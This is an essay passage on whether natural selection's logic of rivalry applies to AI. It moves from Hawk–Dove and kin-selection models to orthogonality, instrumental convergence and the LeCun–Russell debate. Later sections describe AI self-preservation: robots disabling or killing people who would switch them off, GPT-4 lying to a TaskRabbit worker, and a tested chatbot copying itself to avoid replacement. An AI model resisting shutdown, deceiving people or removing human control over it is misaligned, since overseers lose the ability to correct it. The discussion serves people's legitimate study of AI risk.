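# Does Darwinian rivalry carry over to non-biological intelligences?

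## How natural selection makes living things compete

Animals of nearly every species compete with their own kind for food, territory, mates and rank. Biologists explain most of this competition by natural selection. Animals alive today descend from those that left more offspring than their neighbours, often by winning such contests. Humans have a similar evolutionary history, and many psychologists trace ambition, jealousy and violence back to it. Artificial intelligence and the possibility of intelligent life elsewhere raise the question of whether a mind without that history would also compete.

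Writers on this question tend to conflate three claims: that every intelligence wants to dominate others, that natural selection acts on intelligences wherever there are many of them, and that every intelligence has reasons to compete, whatever it wants. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Natural selection acts on bacteria, which want nothing. A man can crave rank all his life and have no children. A machine with no ancestors and no interest in power might still conclude that taking a neighbour's electricity would help it finish its job faster.

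Rivalry here means any behaviour by which one agent gains at another's expense, whether it comes from a motive, a calculation or neither. The term "dominance motive" is narrower and means a wish for rank or power over others for its own sake.

Today's AI systems are the non-biological minds that anyone can examine. A developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network first learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a huge body of mostly human text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing code that has to pass tests. The finished weights are stored in a file that can be copied exactly, and a company may run thousands of identical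 copies at once.

The other candidates are more speculative. Programs might copy themselves from machine to machine without permission, as simple computer viruses already do. Superintelligences would far exceed human ability in almost every field. Alien species might have built machines that outlived them. Unlike the other candidates, those machines would have origins that go back to natural selection on another planet.

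### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness (the expected number of offspring that a variant leaves) passes down the line.

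As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's 1985 restatement of them as a conditional. This reading is useful because it leaves open whether any particular population meets the conditions, which is why people can argue over whether AI development does.

None of the listed conditions requires genes, bodies or brains. Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work as well as Mendelian inheritance, and his survey begins with molecules. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had put strands of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies RNA and the raw materials for making more. Copying errors produced mutants, and the mutants that were copied faster took over. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every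 4.1. At those rates, one resistant molecule becomes about a thousand in twenty minutes, while one original molecule becomes about thirty. A population can therefore undergo selection without containing any minds.

A population can undergo selection without its members taking anything from one another. Lewontin says that competition for a scarce resource is "not integral to the argument", although Darwin came to his theory by reading Malthus on overpopulation and people have pictured selection as a scramble for scarce goods ever since. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty. After ten hours the faster strain outnumbers the slower by 1,024 to one, though neither has deprived the other of food. They begin to compete when the broth runs short,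 because each strain's growth then leaves less food for the other.

Selection can act on several levels at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle multiplies inside the cell at the expense of the normal one. Mould that carries only the abnormal particle dies, so selection between organisms holds back what selection inside them promotes. A more familiar example is a tumour, which Lewontin describes as a cell line that outgrows its neighbours and crowds them out. Biologists use the term "selfish replicators" for things that spread through their effects on their own copying. "Selfish" here describes how copies become more common and implies no motive, and forgetting this causes a good deal of confusion about machines.

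### From offspring to rank

Much of the rivalry between species is about eating. The psychologist Steven Pinker noted in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is a part of some other organism. Plants that happen to carry poisons leave more seed, and animals whose livers break down the poisons eat better. This escalation can continue for as long as both lineages last.

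Rivalry within a species needs a different explanation, and biologists attribute much of it to sex. In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, Trivers (1972) set out to explain why males fight over females much more often than females fight over males. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and lowers the parent's ability to invest in others. Making an egg and guarding a nest both count, but fighting off a rival suitor does not, because it does nothing for the young.

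Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the two sexes must produce the same total number of offspring. If one sex invests much more in each offspring, its members limit how many can be produced. An individual of the sex that invests less can have more offspring by mating with several partners, each of whom makes the larger investment, whereas an individual of the other sex gains little from extra matings. Members of the sex that invests less therefore compete for mates of the other sex.

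Trivers's main evidence came from fruit flies. The geneticist A. J. Bateman had put five males and five virgin females together and used genetic markers to assign every offspring to its parents. About 4% of the females left no surviving offspring, against 21% of the males, and the most successful males had nearly three times as many offspring as the most successful female. The number of offspring a male had rose almost in proportion to the number of times he mated, while a female had few more after her first mating and no more after her second.

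Laboratory flies are a narrow base for a theory of animal life. Species in which males do most of the caring are a better test, because the theory predicts that the sex roles will reverse. In phalaropes (small wading birds), the female lays the eggs and the male broods them. The females are larger, brighter and more aggressive, and fight over males. Pipefish and seahorses show a similar pattern. Trivers admitted that nobody had measured how much each sex invested in these birds, so the match was suggestive rather than quantitative. Still, the reversal supports the theory, which requires two sexes, offspring that need parental investment, and an unequal split of that investment. The theory does not depend on maleness as such, or on intelligence.

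Evolutionary psychologists extended this reasoning to people. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued from their studies of homicide that young men's readiness to kill one another over slights and status grew out of ancestral competition for mates. On this view, a man who fights over an insult need not be thinking about children. Selection would have left him wanting status and dominance for their own sake, because in the past they tended to bring mates and therefore children.

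Rank can come from admiration as well as force. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which others concede out of fear, from prestige, which others grant freely to people whose skills they want to learn. The distinction matters for machines because wanting to be useful and admired differs from wanting to be obeyed, even if both produce effort and can produce rivalry.

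### Why most contests stop short of death

Animals hold back in fights, which is puzzling if winners leave more offspring. Many male snakes wrestle without biting. Mule deer crash antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by saying that killing would harm the species, but it is not obvious how selection on individuals could favor restraint for the species' sake. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) showed that restraint can benefit the individual.

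"The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulated contests between five strategies. "Hawk" always attacked dangerously and continued until it won or was injured. "Mouse" never attacked dangerously and fled from any opponent that did. "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless attacked dangerously, then hit back. "Bully" and "Prober-Retaliator" mixed aggression with caution in other ways. Each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of causing serious injury. Winners earned 60 points, seriously injured contestants lost 100, and uninjured contestants earned up to 20 more for finishing quickly. The simulation ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings.

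A Hawk averaged 80.0 points against a Mouse but minus 19.5 against another Hawk. A Mouse averaged plus 19.5 against a Hawk by running away, so in a population of Hawks, Mice do better and Hawks decline. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against one another, and no other strategy scored higher against them. Maynard Smith and Price called such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that once most of the population follows it, no rare alternative leaves more offspring.

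The result depends on the assumed risk of injury and the payoffs. If the chance of injury rises from one in ten to nine in ten, Hawk becomes stable, because whoever strikes first usually wins. Hawk also does best if retreating uninjured is as bad as being seriously injured, as it would be for an animal whose whole reproductive future depends on a single fight. If injury is instead five times worse, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, caution is favored even more strongly than before.

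A simpler version of the game, with two strategies, makes the arithmetic visible. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and a fight between Hawks leaves the loser with an injury that costs C. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, works the case in which V = 2 and C = 10:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
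| Hawk's average payoff | (V − C)/2 = −4 | V = 2 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Let p be the share of Hawks. A Hawk's average payoff is then −4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 6p, and a Dove's is 1 − p. When Hawks are rare, they average about 2 and Doves about 1, so Hawks spread. When Hawks are common, they mostly injure one another, and Doves spread. The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 6p = 1 − p, or p = 1/5. In general, Hawks settle at V/C of the population, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from injury, provided that C is greater than V. Every animal then averages 0.8, whereas a population of only Doves would average 1. The animals would all do better if they could agree to act as Doves, but they can't make such an agreement.

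When rivals cannot seriously injure each other, a contest can waste the whole value of the prize. The animal that persists longer wins, and Maynard Smith and Price showed that no fixed limit on persistence is stable, since a slightly more persistent rival would always beat it. In the stable strategy, each animal picks the largest loss it will accept at random from an exponential distribution whose mean is V, the value of the prize. Two such animals each lose V/2 on average before one gives up, and each wins the prize half the time, so their average net gain is zero.

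Animals also limit the harm from fighting by forming dominance hierarchies, which *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk-Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) lists among the means of avoiding aggression. The animals fight at first, and afterwards the subordinates submit. The ranking partly reflects the results of those early fights, so the animals don't have to repeat them.

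### Relatives and repeat partners

So far each animal has met only strangers. Selection works differently among relatives, because a gene can also spread through copies of itself in their bodies. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, proposed that selection favours whatever raises an individual's inclusive fitness. This is the individual's own reproduction, excluding whatever neighbours added or took away, plus the individual's effects on those neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness, r, is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and effectively 0 for strangers.

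The idea is usually written as Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is the reproduction the relative gains, and c is the reproduction the helper gives up. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, a line repeated in Discover's *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*. A brother shares half his genes and a cousin an eighth, so either trade would break even. The rule also explains the sterile workers of ant colonies, which raise thousands of brothers and sisters instead of their own young.

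In Hamilton's model, selection favours giving to the nearest relatives and taking from the most distant ones, so kinship reduces rivalry within the family but does not protect outsiders. Hamilton expected generosity to be most common in species whose members stay close to where they were born, and "uninhibited competition" in species that mix freely.

The Hawk–Dove game shows how much kinship reduces aggression. Suppose an animal meets its own type with an extra probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share p are Hawks. A Hawk then meets another Hawk with probability r + (1 − r)p and averages 2 − 6[r + (1 − r)p], while a Dove averages 1 − (1 − r)p. These payoffs use a prize worth V = 2 and a loss from injury of C = 10. Setting the two averages equal gives a Hawk share of V/C − r/(1 − r), which falls from 20% among strangers (r = 0) to zero at r = 1/6.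 *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives the same expression for a game with a third strategy, "eavesdropping", in which animals fight known losers and avoid known winners. In that model eavesdropping usually increases aggression, because winning a fight deters later opponents.

A relatedness of one-sixth is enough for peace only if each animal is a Hawk or a Dove for life. If each animal can instead play Hawk some of the time, the stable probability of doing so is (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r), which reaches zero only for clones (r = 1).

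| Relatedness | Hawks, if each animal has one type for life | Chance of playing Hawk, if each animal can mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | 20% | 20% |
| 1/8 (cousins) | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| 1/6 | 0% | 14.3% |
| 1/2 (full siblings) | 0% | 6.7% |
| 1 (clones) | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the columns reflects a limit on Hamilton's rule. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, explains that the rule works for additive games, in which the benefit I get from your action does not depend on my own. Fighting is not additive. With V = 2 and C = 10, your playing Hawk instead of Dove lowers my payoff by 6 if I am a Hawk but by only 1 if I am a Dove. The biologist Alan Grafen used this game to show that multiplying a relative's payoff by r can give the wrong answer when the strategies are fixed types, though it gives the right one when animals can mix. For fixed types, Bergstrom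 suggests instead that an animal should act as if its relative had a probability r of doing the same thing it does.

Cooperation between non-relatives needs another mechanism, and the standard one is reciprocity, which Trivers proposed in 1971. If a favour reduces the giver's fitness by c, raises the receiver's by b, and is returned with probability w, the giver gains on average when wb > c. The formula resembles Hamilton's, with the chance of return in place of relatedness, but reciprocity requires far more abilities of the animal. Pinker notes that people recognise individuals, remember what each one did, can tell a cheat from an honest partner, and have feelings such as gratitude, guilt and anger that move them to reward and punish. They also gossip and look after their own reputations. Without some equivalent of these abilities, favour-givers are exploited by individuals that accept favours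 and never return them.

Selection therefore does not produce a single attitude toward others. People share, trade and defer to the dominant, as Pinker says, and two people may switch between these depending on their history and what is at stake. Anyone who derives a universal will to dominate from Darwin leaves out much of what his successors worked out.

### The dispute over human beings

Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this explains people. Evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind consists of many specialised programs, called modules, that natural selection shaped for the lives of our distant ancestors. The Yale Review's *Hard Wired* traces the dispute over such ideas to 1975, when the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which offered biological accounts of aggression, territory and dominance in everything from colonial invertebrates to human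 beings. Lewontin and his colleague Stephen Jay Gould were among the first to attack the book. Lewontin's criticism is consistent with the three conditions, which state when selection will occur, because he doubted only that one could pick out a feature of modern society and attribute it to selection. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, place his work on human variation within a longer battle against biological determinism.

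Much of the dispute is political. The Yale Review's essay traces a line from Herbert Spencer and Andrew Carnegie, who regarded competition as a law of progress, through eugenics to current arguments about women in engineering. This history is a reason to check claims about natural hierarchy with unusual care, though it does not by itself prove any of them false.

The two sides disagree directly over the evidence on dominance, and a column in Scientific American describes both. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that men talk, publish and show off as much as they do because women chose mates who displayed. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that men share with chimpanzees an inborn tendency to aggression, including group aggression, and that women's preferences have helped sustain it. The column also cites opposing studies, which suggest that our ancestors, as nomadic foragers,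 were relatively peaceful and egalitarian, and that war appeared only about 12,000 years ago, when people began to settle. It quotes the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who wrote that hunter-gatherers almost everywhere are "fiercely egalitarian and going to great lengths to downplay competition".

If most human societies for most of human history had no chiefs, as Hrdy writes, then human nature does not simply produce steep hierarchies. But Hrdy also describes people going to great lengths to play down competition, so presumably there was some. The forager evidence fits a species in which individuals often want to get ahead and the rest of the group stops them. It fits less well with the idea that nobody wanted to get ahead before farming. The column also objects that theories like Wrangham's blame women for male bullying. That may be a fair complaint about how people use the theory, but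 it has no bearing on whether the theory is correct.

The evidence supports only a modest version of the strong claim. Humans are the one highly intelligent species we can study, and they have exactly the evolutionary history that is supposed to produce a drive for dominance. Yet the amount of open dominance among them varies enormously with how they live.

### What the derivations take for granted

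All of these arguments assume creatures that die, compete for scarce mates, mostly meet others barely related to them, and have minds that nobody can copy or edit. Machines may differ in all of these ways, though some of the differences may not make them gentler.

Competition for mates is the clearest example of a rivalry that does not carry over to AI. An AI system has no sexes and no offspring that need parental investment, so Trivers's argument does not apply to it, and neither does any account of male violence that depends on that argument. The Hawk–Dove game could still apply, because V is the value of any contested resource, which could be processors or electricity as well as a mate.

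Selection does not need death, as the bacteria in their broth showed; different rates of copying are enough. A machine with a backup might have less reason for restraint than a stag, because losing a fight does less harm if its operators can restore a damaged copy by morning. When the prize, V, is worth 2, lowering the harm from losing, C, from 10 to 4 raises the stable share of Hawks from a fifth to a half, and at C = 2 everyone fights. But if defeat would take away something that no backup restores, a system that expects many future opportunities resembles Maynard Smith and Price's long-lived animal, which does better by being cautious.

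Copies of one AI model may not cooperate, even though they look like perfect relatives, with r = 1 and no Hawks. In these models, r measures how much more likely than chance an animal is to meet its own type, so two companies' systems that face each other in a market may be unrelated in this sense. Even identical copies can have opposed goals, as when one is instructed to sell a house at a high price and the other to buy it at a low one. Hamilton's clones cooperate because selection over many generations favored genes that helped their own copies, and a newly copied program has no such history unless someone provides it.

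Machines may lack what restrains competition in living things as well as what drives it. One restraint is reciprocity, which depends on recognising a partner and remembering what it did. A system that begins every conversation with no memory of earlier ones cannot return a favour or punish a cheat. Even with memory, it would be hard to tell thousands of identical copies apart.

The biggest difference between living things and AI systems is that an AI's motives can be edited. A stag cannot remove its readiness to fight, and a person who regrets a jealous temper can only manage it, but developers can retrain a model, and a sufficiently capable system might alter its own weights. An inherited motive then lasts only as long as whoever controls the weights leaves it alone, or as long as something in the training keeps restoring it.

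## Whether intelligence and the wish to dominate come apart

An AI may seem to have no reason to compete with anyone if people can edit its motives and it inherited none from ancestors. Steven Pinker, who argues along these lines, holds that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not supply the goals. A chess program searches for winning moves because programmers made winning its goal, and a stronger version finds better moves without acquiring a wish to humiliate its opponents. Pinker thinks that people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting alpha-male psychology onto it.

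The phalaropes that Trivers described give some support to the idea that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. The females do the fighting over mates, and nobody supposes that they are cleverer than the males. A motive that differs so much between the sexes of one species can hardly be a by-product of intelligence.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. They trace this confusion to our primate ancestors, who used intelligence to gain rank, which brought offspring. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. In their view, that urge comes from instincts that natural selection built into nervous systems, and AI systems lack such instincts because they never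 went through natural selection.

Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also highly intelligent and live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The comparison shows that animals can be intelligent without seeking dominance. It is weaker evidence about machines, since every animal in it evolved, and the males that fight do so for the reason Trivers gave.

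### From "need not" to "will not"

The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals want to survive and dominate because natural selection gave them those wants.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. So an AI system need not want to survive or dominate.
5. So it will not want to.

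Zador and LeCun's reasoning is sound when they write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which means only that the instinct was unnecessary. But they also ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer, "It wouldn't." This stronger claim requires the further premise that only natural selection can give a system such wants.

An AI that did not evolve need not want to dominate, but it could acquire that wish in other ways. Developers could give it an aggressive goal on purpose. It could pick up human motives from human writing, or work out that surviving would help it reach some other goal. Something like natural selection might also act on AI systems after they are built.

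Zador and LeCun say that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people can set an AI's goals reliably. They accept that armies will probably use AI as a weapon and that superintelligent robots under human command might fight a third world war. Such robots would kill people and take their land without wanting to dominate them. So machines could still be rivals to people even if Zador and LeCun are right about motives.

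### The orthogonality thesis

Many people who fear AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, agree with Pinker that intelligence does not supply goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also criticizes the habit of projecting human traits onto other minds, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

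Bostrom expects an alien that evolved to be more like us than an AI would be. Such an alien would probably have motives connected with food, injury, reproduction and its young, and if it were social, it might resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thought goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones, but he was writing before the leading AI systems learned from vast amounts of human text.

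Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it wants for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

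The thesis draws on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who learns that the last bus leaves in five minutes will run for it only if he wants to get home. If Hume was right, discovering what is good would not by itself change what a mind did. This answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and therefore want to do it.

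Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a mind might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. A mind might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals can vary independently depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at achieving goals. He discusses a character, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday he would choose agony the next day over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly around it. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes moral understanding can refuse to call such a mind intelligent,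 but it would be just as good at getting what it wanted.

The thesis implies that a very intelligent machine need not want power or be kind. A system could understand human suffering better than any doctor and use that understanding only to predict what people will buy.

The orthogonality thesis also doesn't establish which goals are likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, even for people who knew how to build one. The thesis therefore supports neither Zador and LeCun's claim that AI will serve the goals we set nor the pessimists' claim that AI will be hostile.

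### Land's objection

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis in his post "Against Orthogonality", arguing that some drives belong to intelligence itself, above all the drive to become more intelligent. Other writers treat self-preservation and gathering resources as means to an AI's ultimate goal, but Land thinks they are the only ultimate goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means. He adds that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence would outcompete one tied to some outside goal.

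Means sometimes become ends. On the evolutionary account of male violence, men want status for its own sake because it used to bring mates. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, calls this a "means-end-reversal" and gives the example of capitalism pursuing resources as an end in themselves. But the same evolutionary process also left people wanting food, sex and the company of friends, and did not make intelligence their one overriding goal.

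An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would also have reason to become more intelligent, since that would help it make more paperclips. Watching it improve itself would not tell us whether it ultimately wanted paperclips or intelligence. Land's claim that the self-improver would win assumes that several systems with different goals are competing. Those systems would have to meet something like Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Land's argument therefore applies to a population of competing minds, and a single mind with no rivals could keep pursuing a goal such as counting grains of sand.

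A more careful version of Land's argument is that strange minds are possible, but a petty goal would handicap them. A mind's goals are expressed in its concepts, and its concepts change as it learns. A system that understood physics far better than we do would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and even a small handicap could matter in ruthless competition. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's picture, in which intelligence can increase while the goal stays the same. Nobody knows how large the handicap would be. Even if Land is right, the winner would have no particular reason to spare humans, who would be using electricity that it could use to think.

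### Is the fear really about companies?

Pinker attributes the fear of AI to male psychology, but the science fiction writer Ted Chiang attributes it to business. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it decides to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because they are used to companies that behave this way, growing as fast as they can and destroying competitors until they have a monopoly. He thinks the people who hold this fear have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", though he accepts that the fear is probably sincere.

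Chiang also finds it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never ask, as most adults can, whether its course of action was a good idea. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the strawberry picker in Musk's example could ask that question and judge its plan by how many strawberries it would yield. People who reconsider a goal and give it up usually do so because they also care about something else, such as their families, but the strawberry picker has no other goal.

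In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to the diagnosis that Silicon Valley had imagined superintelligent AI in its own image. He pointed out that anyone can produce an explanation of this kind. For example, one could say that superstar physicists such as Einstein, who drew money away from the arts, might have imagined black holes in their own image, even though black holes exist. Alexander also disputed the history, since Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky had developed the theory of AI risk before Silicon Valley took it up.

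Commenters on Slate Star Codex complained that Alexander had given no reason to expect an AI to behave dangerously, and that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. Both complaints seem fair. Projection may explain why people hold a fear, but Alexander is still right that critics must first show the fear is mistaken. This applies to Pinker as well.

A company can harm others without wanting rank for its own sake. It has no testosterone and no mates to win, yet it can ruin its rivals. Alexander observes that the people at Facebook know that users value their offline friendships, but that the company has no incentive to act on this. Companies are an imperfect example, because people with evolved motives run them and markets select against the ones that lose money.

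Chiang later put his view differently, telling Ezra Klein in an interview quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* that most anxieties about technology are about how capitalism will use it against us. On this view, what an AI wants hardly matters, because people would be directing it.

### LeCun and his critics

LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook in 2019, and other researchers argued with him and Zador in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. The main reply to LeCun was that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's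 best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and rather incompetent to be unable to add new ones later. He added that people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine designed only to defeat it.

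Zador added that killing people would be risky for the robot because they would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to care about retaliation could find gentler ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The force field would still be rivalry, even though it would injure no one, because the robot would protect its coffee run by taking away people's control over it.

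LeCun's article had said that an AI would not want to take over because it had not evolved, but by this stage he was arguing that engineers would stop it from doing so. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" This forecast about engineers could be right, but the absence of natural selection does not support it.

LeCun's best argument for the forecast was that people can change a machine's objective directly, but can influence one another only through education, laws and punishments. Russell pointed to Facebook, which LeCun had said no longer maximised clicks or used time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this showed that capable people had already given a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that people notice and correct such mistakes.

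The example supports both of them, so the disagreement is about whether people would have time to correct a much more powerful system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, worried that they might not. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, given the stakes.

LeCun also claimed that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and cited orangutans, which he said show no domination behaviour. Orangutans are weak evidence, because a mostly solitary animal has little to gain from ruling others, and his own article with Zador says that males sometimes fight over females. His claim that almost no AI system was autonomous in 2019 was stronger, but that is no longer a safe assumption, because developers now build systems that carry out multi-step plans on their own.

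In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that everyone had missed the right question. Turner thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power would be an AI's best strategy, or that the AI would learn to seek power, given what we believe about the world and the AI's likely goals. This question is better than asking whether an AI would want to dominate, because the claim that it need not want to is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 90%.

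LeCun has since compared future AI to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often cleverer than their bosses but mostly don't want to replace them. But some dictators began as capable subordinates. And a system whose goals differ from those of the people it works for can end up in conflict with them even if it doesn't want to take their place. While it was weak, its best course might be to do as they asked, because useful systems get more computers and authority.

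### Harari at Davos and the reply in Quanta

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2026) made a claim almost opposite to LeCun's in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. He said that four billion years of evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive and have already learned to lie. He compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a king of the Britons hired to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were rich, weak and divided, and took the country.

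Evolution doesn't support such a general claim. Bacteria and plants survive without wanting anything, and many animals that do want to live rely on fleeing or on help from relatives. The mercenaries are a better argument, because their example shows how dangerous it is to rely on someone stronger than yourself. But they were humans who could want land for themselves, and the dispute is about whether an AI would want anything similar.

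*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine in April 2026, challenged the evidence about AI. In a story Harari had often told, OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and told him it had a vision impairment. Quanta's essayist checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the model to hire someone, said it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. They also reminded it of the plan when it lost track.

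The researchers came up with the plan, but GPT-4 made up the vision impairment. The essayist argues that this was the most plausible excuse, because many people who cannot see captchas well complain about them online. That may explain the lie, but GPT-4 still deceived the worker. The story is a poor illustration of Harari's rule, though, because GPT-4 lied to complete a task, and nothing in the story suggests that it wanted to survive.

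The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that learned it was to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it did not want to be shut down. According to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, show that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that its replacement would not pursue that goal, along with details of how the chatbot might copy itself.

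Hinton told the essayist that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it must survive to reach its goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, saying that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody stops him. That is true of people, who want many things besides coffee, but a chatbot told that only its goal matters is closer to Russell's robot, which resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee.

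The transcripts weaken the two stories as evidence that AI systems have spontaneously developed a will to live, but they cannot show that no system ever will develop one. The essayist goes further and concludes that we have no reason to fear AIs that trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". But a user who tells an AI to finish a job whatever happens may not realise that this permits such behaviour. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

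## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to compete

Russell's coffee robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If the argument is right, a machine can become a rival with only a goal and the ability to plan.

### From a chess robot to a bank robbery

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument well known. His 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a fuller version, with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Bostrom's list of convergent means is much the same: surviving, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology,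 and acquiring resources.

Like the coffee robot, a chess robot has reason to survive, because it can't win games if it is unplugged. It therefore has reason to stop a roboticist who tries to unplug it. If he is likely to keep trying, it has reason to kill him, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to. It also has reason to store backups and spread copies of itself across different places. Bostrom points out that the original robot's survival may then matter less, because a successor with the same goal could continue the work. Omohundro thinks the original would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

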